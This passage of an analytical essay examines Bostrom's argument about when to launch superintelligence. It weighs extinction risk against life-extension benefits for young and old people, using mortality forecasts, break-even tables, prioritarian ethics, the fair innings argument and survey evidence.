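Several readers of the forum version suggested cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it worked, people who died during the gap could still benefit. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that current methods preserve people well enough, but notes that hardly anyone has signed up.

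Another reader questioned whether everyone would get the treatment. If only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. This is an extreme case, and governments would be under great pressure to pay for a cure for ageing. But even a few years of high prices or scarce supplies would matter to people with only a few years left.

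### What the trend in lifespans shows

Ordinary medical progress is very unlikely to produce lives of several centuries. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses six methods to forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. Among people born between 1900 and 1938, the highest national life expectancy rose by about 0.46 years with each birth year. If that pace had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The forecast gain for those born from 1939 to 2000 is only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and no group in the study is forecast to reach an average of 100.

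Forecasts like these have sometimes been too pessimistic, so the researchers tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans were already known. Some of the forecasts were too low, but the errors for the leading countries were too small to explain the whole slowdown.

The slowdown in life expectancy gains is weak evidence about whether a drug could slow ageing. In Switzerland, 54% of the slowdown comes from smaller gains among children under five, and only 5% from people over 60. Rich countries have already prevented most child deaths, so they can't repeat that improvement.

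In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued that radical life extension is unlikely this century. They studied data from 1990 to 2019 for countries with long life expectancies. Average lifespans rose over that period but the maximum did not, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024). No more than 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100, according to the paper's abstract, as quoted by the American Federation for Aging Research.

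To show how far the world is from radical life extension, Olshansky's team also calculated how long people in Japan would live if it were achieved. About a fifth of women there would live past 120 and 6% would reach 150, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. The oldest person on record died at 122.

Death rates at very old ages also point to a persistent obstacle to life extension. Populations with very different death rates in middle age have increasingly similar ones in old age. *The Compensation Effect of Mortality* (Gavrilova and Gavrilov, 2025) used United Nations data from 1980 to 2020 to estimate the age at which the rates meet. In industrialised countries it was between 95 and 100, about the same as estimates from more than thirty years earlier, even though medicine has helped far more people reach old age.

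History gives some support to the more hopeful view. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) reports that many people in the 1960s thought death rates had little further to fall, just before better prevention and treatment of heart disease brought large gains. Lifespans have also passed several supposed limits. Longevity is still improving in parts of Spain, Italy and Switzerland, and new treatments for cancer or dementia could bring another large gain.

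None of this research settles what superintelligence could do. Olshansky's conclusion applies "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed", which is what supporters of faster AI development expect AI to achieve. The trends do show that AI would need new methods, because more of what medicine already does would not extend life enough.

### Can treatment help people who are already old?

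The 80-year-old needs a treatment that repairs damage or at least stops it from getting worse, and some evidence from animals is encouraging. According to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five* (2025), silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. Epigenetic reprogramming, which partly returns adult cells to a younger state, is more relevant to the 80-year-old because it has lengthened the remaining lives of animals that were already old. But these animals live for only weeks or a few years, and a treatment that helps them may do much less for people.

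Reprogramming also carries risks. *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), co-written by an expert in cancer cell biology, doubts that any of the leading proposals will let people live as long as they like. It argues that the body's parts depend on one another so closely that it would be extremely hard to hold back ageing without serious side effects. A superintelligence might solve that problem, but doing so may take more than intelligence.

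People can also live longer without staying young. Between 1990 and 2016, life expectancy in the United States rose by 4.5 years for men and 2.4 for women, but about a quarter of the men's gain and a third of the women's were years in poor health, according to *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (2026). Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years depends on old people regaining the low death rate of the young, and no existing treatment comes close to achieving that.

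Trials in people are still at an early stage. Several experimental approaches have extended animals' lives and are beginning to show promise in humans, according to a summary of Nature's *Could humans live to 150?*. But *Progress Isn't Fast Enough*, a reply to Olshansky on Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for longer lives, concedes that treatments aimed at ageing itself are not yet widely used in clinics. It still argues that betting against radical life extension this century is foolish, because companies are now trying to treat the causes of ageing and not just its symptoms.

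The Nature article also describes a researcher's bet, made in 2000, that the first person to live to 150 had already been born. Another longevity researcher thinks the prediction is fantastical. Even if it is right, the first person to reach 150 could be someone who was a baby in 2000 and reaches that age in 2150, so the prediction offers little hope to someone who is 80 now.

Many people who predict rapid success stand to gain from being believed. Amodei, who expects quick cures for most major diseases, runs a company that sells AI. Insilico Medicine needs investors to believe in drugs found with AI. Campaigners for longer lives want more money for ageing research, and so do many of the scientists who do it. Sceptics can have interests too. Olshansky argues that only slowing ageing can bring large gains, which is also a reason to fund ageing research. These interests are a reason to give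 more weight to results in people than to confident predictions of dates, though they don't make anyone wrong.

### Slowing ageing without superintelligence

If medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, young and middle-aged people would have much less reason to accept an early launch. They could wait for the medicine while researchers make AI safer. Weaker AI might help develop it, as it has already helped develop the drug rentosertib.

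De Grey (2004) argued in *Escape Velocity* that a modest success in extending life could lead to much larger ones, so the first treatment wouldn't have to be a complete cure. If a treatment gave a 60-year-old another twenty years, a better one might arrive during those years, and a still better one after that. He used the term "escape velocity" for the point at which medicine adds time faster than ageing takes it away.

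Bostrom accepts that progress of this kind would change the best launch date. In one example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. He suggests that it might then make sense to launch in 50 years, when the AI risk would be very low. People would face about today's death rates for five years and about a tenth of those rates for the other 45, so the whole wait would carry less risk of death than ten years at today's rates.

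Bostrom also calculates the best pause if everyone's death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI becomes possible. In his scenario where AGI is five years away, if the risk today is 20%, the best pause rises from nine months to 1.3 years. If the risk is 50%, it rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. These increases are fairly small because most of the safety gains come early in the pause and because he discounts later years at 3% a year. If the risk today is 80%, halving the discount rate to 1.5% lengthens the best pause from 7.4 years to 22.

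If ordinary medicine gave everyone a 20-year-old's death rate, an 80-year-old could wait as long as a 20-year-old without a higher risk of dying first, and their conflict over timing would largely disappear.

One reader of the forum version complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medical progress is without superintelligence. He tries many rates of safety progress, but considers this medical progress only by supposing that it happens, so his main results treat its probability as close to zero. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine had been slow and that expensive treatments might not reach enough people to make a global difference, but he gave no probability. His point about cost also applies, at least at first, to treatments that superintelligence discovers.

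The missing probability matters a lot for young people. Suppose ordinary medicine might produce the same 1,400-year treatment in twenty years, without superintelligence. The table shows the break-even risk for launching now rather than never, assuming a successful launch would bring the treatment immediately.

| Chance that ordinary medicine succeeds | Age 20 | Age 60 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
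| None | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| 10% | 86% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 49% | 65% | 98% |

Nearly all 20-year-olds and about two-thirds of 60-year-olds would live to see the treatment, so they would have much more to lose from a failed launch. Very few 80-year-olds would live that long, so the prospect of treatment barely changes how much risk they should accept. The critic is right that Bostrom leaves out something important, but including it would widen the disagreement between old and young unless the treatment came soon.

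### The case for speed at lower odds

The next table shows how the break-even risk changes when a successful launch might not lead to life extension. If no treatment comes, survivors live out their ordinary lives. The table covers Bostrom's 1,400-year case and his case of 20 extra years. In both cases, any treatment arrives at launch.

| Chance of life extension after a successful launch | Age 60, 1,400 years | Age 80, 1,400 years | Age 60, 20 extra years | Age 80, 20 extra years |
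|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 98% | 99% | 46% | 68% |
| 50% | 97% | 99% | 30% | 52% |
| 10% | 85% | 94% | 8% | 18% |
| 1% | 37% | 60% | 0.8% | 2% |

If success brings 1,400 years of life, only very strong doubts about medicine would defeat the argument. An 80-year-old would break even on a 20% risk of extinction with only a 1-in-600 chance of life extension. Some readers will conclude that the argument is robust. Others will distrust a calculation in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a one-in-five chance that everyone dies. They have a good reason to distrust it, because Bostrom chose the size of the benefit somewhat arbitrarily.

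The argument is much weaker if AI brings only 20 extra years. With a 10% chance of success, even the 80-year-old should reject a launch with a 20% risk if the only alternative is never launching.

Waiting for a safer launch is usually a more realistic alternative. The table below gives the best delay when the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

| Chance of life extension after a successful launch | Age 60, 1,400 years | Age 80, 1,400 years | Age 60, 20 extra years | Age 80, 20 extra years |
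|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 6 years | None | 10 years | 6 months |
| 50% | 6 years | None | 12 years | 2 years |
| 10% | 7 years | None | 18 years | 7 years |
| 1% | 11 years | 1 year | 27 years | 16 years |

If life extension offers 1,400 years, both people's best delays stay almost the same as long as its probability is at least 10%. Lower odds reduce both what a person gains by surviving the launch and what they lose by dying before it. These effects nearly cancel until the odds are so low that ordinary life becomes a large part of what is at stake. If life extension offers only 20 extra years, ordinary life is a large part of the stakes at any odds, and the 80-year-old should want to wait seven years even at a 10% chance of success.

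The 80-year-old usually has a higher break-even risk than the 60-year-old, but a long delay between launch and treatment can reverse this. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a successful launch leads to 1,400-year lives. If the treatment arrives at launch, the break-even risk for launching now instead of never is 60% for the 80-year-old and 37% for the 60-year-old. If it arrives ten years later, the figures are 39% and 34%. If it arrives twenty years later, they are about 5% and 28%.

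## Who counts as worse off, the old or the young?

Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. This favors launching superintelligence earlier if the old are worse off and later if the young are. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off makes the best launch date earlier. Economists who study ordinary dangers, such as air pollution, find that the same kind of priority favors the young.

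Part of Bostrom's case has little to do with age. People who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose if a launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. A 30-year-old with a fatal disease is worse off than a healthy one on almost any measure. It is harder to say whether a healthy 20-year-old is worse off than a healthy 80-year-old, because the 20-year-old has had little life so far but the 80-year-old has little left.

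Bostrom separates two reasons for giving an extra year to someone whose life would be short, only one of which depends on who is worse off. The first is that the year may do more good in a short life, just as a hundred dollars usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. The second is the prioritarian reason that the person is worse off overall. If the rich person had run out of cash and needed a taxi home, so that the money would help both equally, a prioritarian would still give it to the poor person.

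He considers four ways that length of life might affect how well off a person is. The table applies them to our two people, using the 2024 American death rates.

| Measure | Age 20 | Age 80 | Who is worse off | Timing that priority favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years remaining | 59.7 | 9.4 | The 80-year-old | Earlier |
| Years already lived | 20 | 80 | The 20-year-old | Later |
| Total lifespan | 79.7 | 89.4 | The 20-year-old, unless medicine improves quickly | Later, unless medicine improves quickly |
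| Chance of a "full cup" of 70 years | 79% | 100% | The 20-year-old | Later |

### Years remaining and years already lived

It seems unfortunate to be close to sickness and death, so we might think people with fewer years left are worse off. Bostrom notes that this view would strengthen the case for an early launch, because the people who need it most urgently would also get extra weight.

Bostrom rejects the view that people who have lived longer are better off because they have already enjoyed more of life. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at 30. There is one dose of a therapy that would let either of them live to 50. If years already lived were what mattered, the 10-year-old would have the stronger claim to the dose. Bostrom finds that implausible. He thinks their claims are equal or, if not, that the 20-year-old's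 may be stronger, since the 20-year-old has only ten years left.

The example is convincing, but it works because both patients would have equally long lives without the therapy. Suppose instead that the disease will kill both of them tomorrow, and the dose would give either one another twenty years. Without it, one would die at 10 and the other at 20. Many people would now think the 10-year-old has the stronger claim. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* similarly bases priority for the young on the age at which patients would die without treatment, not on their present age.

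An AI catastrophe is more like the second case than the first, because everyone would die at their present age. Bostrom's example therefore shows that past years don't matter in themselves but do matter when death is close, because they then make up nearly all of a person's life.

### Total lifespan

Bostrom prefers to judge who is worse off by how long each person's whole life would be without superintelligence. Old people have already survived the dangers that kill some people early, but young people will benefit from decades of medical progress. He extrapolates recent trends in rich countries and suggests that total lifespan may be shortest for people now aged about 80, and longer for people further from that age in either direction. Since far more people are well below 80 than well above it, he concludes that giving priority to the worse off on this measure would give the interests of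 the young less weight.

American figures only partly support this. Life expectancy in the United States rose by about 3.5 years between 1990 and 2016, or roughly 0.13 years per calendar year. The next table assumes, as a rough guide, that people gain 0.13 years of life expectancy for each further year they would otherwise live. The last column doubles that rate.

| Age today | Total lifespan at 2024 death rates | With progress at the 1990–2016 pace | With progress twice as fast |
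|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 89 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | 87 | 95 |
| 40 | 81 | 86 | 92 |
| 60 | 84 | 87 | 90 |
| 80 | 89 | 91 | 92 |
| 90 | 95 | 95 | 96 |

Progress does produce a U-shaped curve, but its lowest point is in middle age at the 1990–2016 pace and around 60 at twice that pace. The 20-year-old has a longer expected life than the 80-year-old only if progress is about one and a half times as fast as between 1990 and 2016. Some rich countries have improved faster than the United States, so Bostrom could be right about them. In the United States, though, priority based on total lifespan would mostly favor people in middle age. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay for them is about 6 to 15 years.

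Bostrom's conclusion is much stronger if ordinary medicine is close to a breakthrough. Suppose people alive in twenty years will live to 200 even without superintelligence. A 20-year-old has a 97% chance of surviving until then and can expect a total lifespan of about 195 years. An 80-year-old has a 4% chance and can expect about 93 years. The old would then be far worse off, and giving them priority would favor launching superintelligence earlier.

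In poor countries, many children die before age five, so newborns have lower expected lifespans than young adults who survived childhood. Bostrom says the overall effect of these differences isn't clear without detailed calculations.

### The "full cup" view

The fourth measure compares a person to a cup that can hold only so much life. On this view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living much longer than that adds little. Bostrom accepts that this view would make the best timeline much longer. It reduces the value of a successful launch, since most of the 1,400 years would come after the cup is full. It also makes the young worse off than the old, because they might not reach seventy, and gives them more to lose from an early launch than people over seventy, who have little to lose.

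The effect on the 20-year-old is large. At 2024 death rates, a 20-year-old has a 79% chance of reaching 70. The table shows how the launch date would change that chance if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

| Launch date | A 20-year-old's chance of reaching 70 |
|---|---|
| Never | 79% |
| Now | 77% |
| After 10 years | 90% |
| After 23 years | 93% |

If the 20-year-old's only goal were to reach 70, the break-even risk for launching now instead of never would be about 18%, compared with 96% when all 1,400 years count. Someone who cares about a normal lifespan, and not much about living for centuries, should therefore be far more cautious than Bostrom's main models suggest.

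Bostrom thinks the full cup view is a mistake, because people who hold it may be confusing age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. If AI restored people to youthful health, and their friends and family could also expect long lives, their later years might be as good as their earlier ones.

He also cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance. When asked again a year later, the survivors were willing to give up even less time. These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that life after seventy is nearly worthless to the person living it.

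Under the fair innings argument, we can give priority to people under seventy without thinking that later years have little value. Similarly, we may think that a homeless person should get a house before someone else gets a second one, even if the second house would be worth a lot to its owner.

### The fair innings argument

In *The Value of Life*, John Harris used "fair innings", after the cricket term for a turn to bat, to mean a reasonable length of life, perhaps seventy years. On the fair innings argument, everyone should have an equal chance to live that long, and any further life is "the sort of bonus which may be canceled" if necessary to help others reach the same age. Harris's reason for taking the argument seriously, quoted in Wagland's *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life*, is that dying in old age is a misfortune for someone who wants to live, but dying early is both a misfortune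 and a tragedy.

Harris named the fair innings argument but accepted it only in a limited form. In his anti-ageist argument, everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim to do so. Tsuchiya (2000) explains in *QALYs and ageism* that Harris would use the fair innings argument only as "a counsel of despair", when rescuers can't save both a person who has had a fair innings and one who has not. If both people are below the threshold, or both are above it, he would toss a coin. He thinks choosing someone for being slightly younger would be invidious.

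The philosopher Michael Lockwood drops the threshold and argues that it is inequitable for one person to die early while another who has already lived longer gets still more time. Klemens Kappel and Peter Sandøe take a similar view, saying that extending old people's lives instead of young people's is like "giving money to the rich instead of the poor".

The health economist Alan Williams (1997) turned the idea of a fair innings into a system of weights. An extra healthy year would count for more than one if the person could expect fewer healthy years over their whole life than a fair innings, and for less if they could expect more. The weights would depend on how much total health the public was willing to give up to make lifespans more equal.

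Harris and Williams can disagree about whom to save. Suppose a treatment could give a 20-year-old ten more years or an 80-year-old more than ten, and each year is weighted 1.5 for the 20-year-old and 0.8 for the 80-year-old. The 20-year-old's ten years count as 15. If the 80-year-old would gain fifteen years, they count as 12, so Williams would treat the 20-year-old. If the 80-year-old would gain twenty years, they count as 16, and he would treat the 80-year-old. On Harris's threshold version, the 20-year-old comes first in both cases. The difference matters for AI because 1,400 extra years for an old person could outweigh almost any system of weights, but not a strict threshold.

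According to *One and done?*, Williams wrote that his view "calls for self-restraint by us elderly", especially those who had enjoyed good health. For the timing of AI, this would mean accepting a delay that gives young people a better chance of a normal life, even though many old people would die waiting. But the argument doesn't justify waiting forever. In the last table, extending the delay from 10 years to 23 raises the 20-year-old's chance of reaching 70 by only three percentage points.

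#### Rivlin's criticism

In *Why the fair innings argument is not persuasive*, the ethicist Rivlin concludes that the fair innings argument should not be used to deny treatment to elderly patients. He questions whether a fair share of life exists at all. He also objects that people who use the argument usually consider only the length of a life when they talk about fairness. A person who reaches 75 after decades of poverty and illness may have had less than their fair share of good things, while someone who dies at 65 may have had more than most.

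Some old people have had worse lives than some younger people, which is a serious problem for any rule based only on age. It is less of a problem for prioritarians, who can count the quality of people's lives as well as their length. They would then give some 80-year-olds priority over some 40-year-olds, though the average 20-year-old would still have had much less life than the average 80-year-old.

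Rivlin also distinguishes what is unfair from what is unfortunate. If a 20-year-old dies of a rare disease that nobody could have prevented, we may call it terrible luck without thinking anyone treated them unfairly. This objection has less force when the risk comes from people's choices. If developers launch a dangerous AI when they could have waited, a 20-year-old who dies as a result was not merely unlucky, and neither was an 80-year-old who dies because developers waited longer than they needed to.

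#### Does a fair innings grow when people live longer?

A fair innings of seventy or eighty years reflects how long people live now. Tsuchiya says that in a society where half the people died before 50, a fair innings would probably be about 50 years or less. If it rises with ordinary lifespans, a cure for ageing would greatly increase it. Bostrom notes in a footnote that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years.

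Farrant (2008), in *The fair innings argument and increasing life spans*, argues that longer life spans undermine the fair innings argument. He thinks life expectancy at birth is a poor standard for a normal lifespan, and that a biological limit to human life would be a better one. But many theories of ageing imply that this limit depends on the ageing process itself. If medicine can slow that process, only the progress of medicine limits how long people can live. Then there is no natural lifespan after which a person has had their share, and so no good reason to refuse them treatment because they have passed it.

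Whether the 80-year-old counts as worse off than the 20-year-old depends heavily on how long a fair innings is. If it is 70 years, the 80-year-old has had a full share and the 20-year-old less than a third of one. If it is 500 years, they have had 16% and 4%, so both are far below the threshold, and the person more likely to die before the cure arrives has the stronger complaint.

Farrant's argument is strongest once a life-extending treatment exists. It would be hard to tell an 80-year-old that they had already had a full life if everyone younger was about to get several more centuries. Before then, nobody has lived 500 years, and the old haven't had less life than anyone else. But the launch date affects who will live long enough to get the treatment, so the people choosing it can't simply assume today's lifespans.

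### The value of reducing someone's risk of death

Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021) formalize the idea mathematically in *Fair innings?*. They study the "social value of risk reduction", which is how much better a small cut in one person's present risk of death makes things overall, per unit of risk. Calculating it requires a way of adding up people's well-being over their whole lives.

Let *U* be the lifetime well-being a person actually ends up with, and let *V* be its expected value, averaged over the possible lengths of their life. Let *g* be a function that rises with well-being but gets steadily flatter, such as the square root. A flatter curve means that the same gain counts for less when a person already has more. The three ways of scoring a policy are:

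- Utilitarian: add up *V* for everyone.
- Ex ante prioritarian: add up *g*(*V*) for everyone.
- Ex post prioritarian: add up the expected value of *g*(*U*) for everyone.

An ex ante prioritarian gives priority to people with poor prospects, and an ex post prioritarian gives it to people whose lives turn out badly. From these scores, Adler and colleagues derive the value of reducing one person's risk:

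- Utilitarian value = expected *U* if the person survives the present period − *U* if they die now
- Ex ante prioritarian value = *g*′(*V*) × the utilitarian value
- Ex post prioritarian value = expected *g*(*U*) if the person survives the present period − *g*(*U*) if they die now

Here *g*′(*V*) is the slope of the curve at the person's expected lifetime well-being. The curve is steeper for people with worse prospects, so they get more weight.

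#### A 20-year-old and a 70-year-old

Adler and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Greg Bognar. A 20-year-old and a 70-year-old would each live ten more healthy years with a drug, but there is only one dose. To add uncertainty, suppose each has a 50% chance of dying now and will otherwise live exactly ten more years. Count one unit of well-being for each year of life, and let *g* be the square root.

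The 20-year-old will live to either 20 or 30, an average of 25, and the 70-year-old to either 70 or 80, an average of 75. The utilitarian values survival at ten years for each of them. The ex ante prioritarian multiplies those ten years by the slope of the square root at each person's average, which is 0.1 at 25 and about 0.058 at 75, to get the values in the table. The ex post prioritarian compares √30 − √20 with √80 − √70.

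| Value per unit of risk removed | Age 20 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 10 | 10 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 1.01 | 0.58 |

Values can be compared only within a row, because the square root changes the units. Both kinds of prioritarian value the 20-year-old's safety about 1.7 times as much as the other person's, although both people would gain the same number of years.

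Adler and colleagues prove that this happens for any curve that keeps getting flatter. They compare an older and a younger person with the same income and the same chance of surviving each year of life. If reducing the younger person's risk has at least as much utilitarian value as reducing the older person's, it has more prioritarian value, a result they call "Priority for the Young". They also prove that the value of reducing the younger person's risk, divided by the value of reducing the older person's, is higher on either prioritarian view than on the utilitarian one. Prioritarians can still favor the older person, but only if that person would gain enough extra well-being.

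#### Simulated values for Americans

In most real cases, the young also have more years to gain. Adler estimates the combined effect by simulating 25 groups of Americans, one for each combination of five ages and five income levels. The simulation uses American survival rates and assumes that extra income adds less to well-being the richer a person is. The table gives the value of the same small cut in risk for people in the lowest income group, with the value at age 60 set to 1. The prioritarian values are ex post.

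| Age | Utilitarian | Moderate priority | Strong priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With moderate priority, *g* is the logarithm of lifetime well-being. If we measure well-being in years, a small gain for someone with 20 years counts four times as much as the same gain for someone with 80. With strong priority, *g* is −1 divided by lifetime well-being, and the same gain counts sixteen times as much.

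Adler also estimates how much it would be worth paying for a measure that cuts one age group's risk by 5 in 100,000, if everyone shares the cost equally. When the measure protects 20-year-olds, a utilitarian would accept a cost of up to $72 per person, and someone who gives strong priority to the worse off would accept up to $223. When it protects 60-year-olds, the limits are $27 and $20.

The simulation stops at age 60, but we can extend the same reasoning to our 80-year-old if we count only years of life. Suppose the 20-year-old will live to 79.7 and the 80-year-old to 89.4 unless they die today. To a utilitarian, saving the 20-year-old is worth 6.4 times as much as saving the 80-year-old. The ratio rises to about 12 with moderate priority and about 28 with strong priority.

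### Why the two approaches disagree

Adler and colleagues assume that two people of different ages face the same death rates at each stage of life. The older person has already survived the earlier stages, so their expected total lifespan is longer. Bostrom assumes enough medical progress to give the younger person the longer expected lifespan. This difference explains part of the disagreement about who is worse off, but the choices they study also differ.

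A cut in pollution gives people a better chance of finishing a life of normal length. Even with the cut, the 20-year-old can expect a total lifespan of about 80 years and the 80-year-old about 89. An early launch of superintelligence is a gamble on a much longer life. If it succeeds, people will live so long that the 60-year age difference hardly matters. If developers wait, the old will probably die with ordinary lifespans while the young live for centuries, so the old could end up with far less life in total even though they had lived longer before the launch.

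We can test how priority affects this choice by comparing an immediate launch with a ten-year wait. Suppose again that the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, reaching 7% after ten years, and that a successful launch gives everyone exactly 1,400 more years. Waiting raises the 20-year-old's expected remaining life by about 180 years and lowers the 80-year-old's by about 540. The old person's loss is three times the young person's gain, so a utilitarian who considered only these two people would launch now.

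The next table applies Adler's two levels of priority to the total lifespans of the 80-year-old and the 20-year-old. Each number is the older person's loss from waiting divided by the younger person's gain. A number above 1 favors launching now, and a number below 1 favors waiting.

| | No priority | Moderate priority | Strong priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Ex post | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

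As Bostrom says, the more weight an ex ante prioritarian gives to the worse off, the stronger the case for launching now. In this example, an 80-year-old who has to wait has the worst prospect, with an expected total lifespan of about 660 years. The 20-year-old can expect at least 1,140 years on either plan.

For the ex post prioritarian, giving more priority to the worse off weakens the case for launching now and can reverse it. If developers launch immediately, the 20-year-old has a 20% chance of dying at 20, which is the worst result for anyone. The 80-year-old will have had at least 80 years whatever happens. If the worse off get strong priority, preventing the death at 20 matters more than giving the 80-year-old a better chance of living to 1,480.

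Bostrom's claim that priority for the worse off shortens timelines is too general. The effect on timelines depends on whether we give priority to people with poor prospects or to people whose lives turn out badly. Both views favor the young when the choice is about ordinary risks, so Adler and colleagues' results don't show which view is right about AI.

The example also includes only two people. Most people alive today are young enough to do better with a ten-year wait than with an immediate launch. Once everyone is included, even an ex ante prioritarian might therefore favor the wait, depending on how much extra weight the old receive.

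### Age in government decisions

Governments have to compare risks to people of different ages. Most economists do this with the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much people would pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

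Older people have fewer years to protect, which tends to lower this value, but a person's willingness to pay also depends on how much money they have. In Adler and colleagues' simulation, the value falls with age after 40. For some income groups, it first rises during early adulthood, when people earn little, so a 20-year-old may get a lower value than a 40-year-old despite having more years to lose.

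Income has an even larger effect. In the same simulation, the value is generally more than 20 times as high for someone near the top of the income distribution as for someone of the same age near the bottom. With moderate priority for the worse off, the social value of risk reduction is still higher for the young but almost the same for rich and poor. Adler and colleagues think this fits widely held views about saving lives.

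In practice, American agencies usually avoid these differences by using one average value for everyone, so preventing the death of an 80-year-old counts as much as preventing the death of a 20-year-old. Adler and colleagues object that this is inconsistent with both the theory behind cost-benefit analysis and all three of their own methods.

In 2003, the US Environmental Protection Agency faced protests for valuing the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults in one of its estimates of the benefits of cleaner air. Opponents called this the "senior death discount", and the agency abandoned it. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, treat the hostile reaction as one sign of widespread interest in valuing everyone's safety equally.

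The discount was small compared with the difference in remaining years. If the agency had counted only remaining years, it would have valued an 80-year-old's life at 77% less than a 40-year-old's. An open policy of launching AI later because old people have less to lose would probably face at least as much opposition as the discount did.

Hospitals faced a more direct choice during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they feared running out of intensive care beds. *Systemising triage*, a review of guidelines for rationing care, found that only a few used the fair innings argument. The guidelines for Australia and New Zealand gave priority to younger patients who had lived through fewer stages of life, but only when patients ranked similarly on medical grounds. Canadian and Pakistani guidelines made similar suggestions. Belgium's bioethics committee and Spain's health ministry rejected the idea, which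 the Spanish ministry considered a violation of equal human dignity.

### Surveys on saving the young or the old

When researchers ask people to choose between saving younger and older people, the answers usually favor the young. Tsuchiya lists several early surveys. In one, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) asked people in about 3,000 American households to choose between programmes that would save different numbers of people at different ages. For the median respondent, saving one 20-year-old was as good as saving seven 60-year-olds.

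The median answer of seven is a much stronger preference for the young than remaining years alone would justify, since a 20-year-old American has about 2.5 times as many years left as a 60-year-old. In Adler's simulation, the ratio for the lowest income group is 2.8 for a utilitarian, 5.3 with moderate priority for the worse off and 12.2 with strong priority, so seven falls between the two prioritarian figures. People may also have had other reasons for their choice, such as the children a young adult might be raising.

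Later research has had similar results. *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* reports that in studies of hypothetical choices, people's preferences fit the fair innings argument better than two rival principles. One gives priority to patients who would lose the largest share of their remaining healthy life, and the other to those with the most severe illness. The first would give an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old equal priority if a disease was about to kill them both, because each would lose all of their remaining healthy life.

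*Access to novel drugs and therapeutics for children and youth* describes panels of citizens discussing how to spend public money on new drugs. The panellists overwhelmingly wanted to put children before adults. Some said that children had a right to as much time as anyone else, while others pointed to what children might still achieve. These discussions show people's reasons better than a survey can, but they don't show how many old people's lives the panellists would have given up for one child's.

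The survey results are compatible with the anger over the senior death discount. Someone may think that rescuers who can't save everyone should save the young first, and still object when a government puts a lower price on old people's lives in its ordinary decisions. The respondents were thinking about normal lifespans, so a person who would save one 20-year-old instead of seven 60-year-olds might choose differently if each of the seven could live another thousand years.

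## Is an equal chance of death an equal burden?

If superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone today, a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old would be equally likely to die from it. An ex ante egalitarian still has to choose which prospect should be equal: the chance of dying, the expected loss, the overall gain or the length of a whole life. The choice matters because the two people are equal on some of these measures and far apart on others.

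The table compares never launching, launching now at a 10% risk, and launching in five years at an 8% risk. It uses 2024 American death rates and Bostrom's assumption that success gives everyone 1,400 more years on average. Each cell lists the figure for the 20-year-old first, then the 80-year-old's.

| What might be equal | Never launch | Launch now | Launch in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying in the catastrophe | 0 and 0 | 10% and 10% | 8% and 6% |
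| Expected years of ordinary life lost to it | 0 and 0 | 6.0 and 0.9 | 4.4 and 0.4 |
| Expected remaining years | 60 and 9 | 1,260 and 1,260 | 1,290 and 960 |
| Expected total lifespan | 80 and 89 | 1,280 and 1,340 | 1,310 and 1,040 |

### The chance of death

Giving everyone the same chance of death is a way to respect them equally. A regulator who sets one limit for everybody doesn't have to ask how long anyone has left to live, or whether those years are worth protecting. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a yearly chance of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industrial hazard should impose on any member of the public, whether they are 20 or 80. Because the limit applies to each person, it also protects small groups, such as the ten nearest neighbours of a factory that endangers only them and so could look very safe on average across a city.

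Economists have a related idea called risk equity, which Hammitt and Treich (2021) define in *Fatality Risk Regulation* as a more equal distribution of risk for the same expected number of deaths. The risk of an AI catastrophe today looks perfectly fair by this definition, because it adds equally to everyone's chance of dying.

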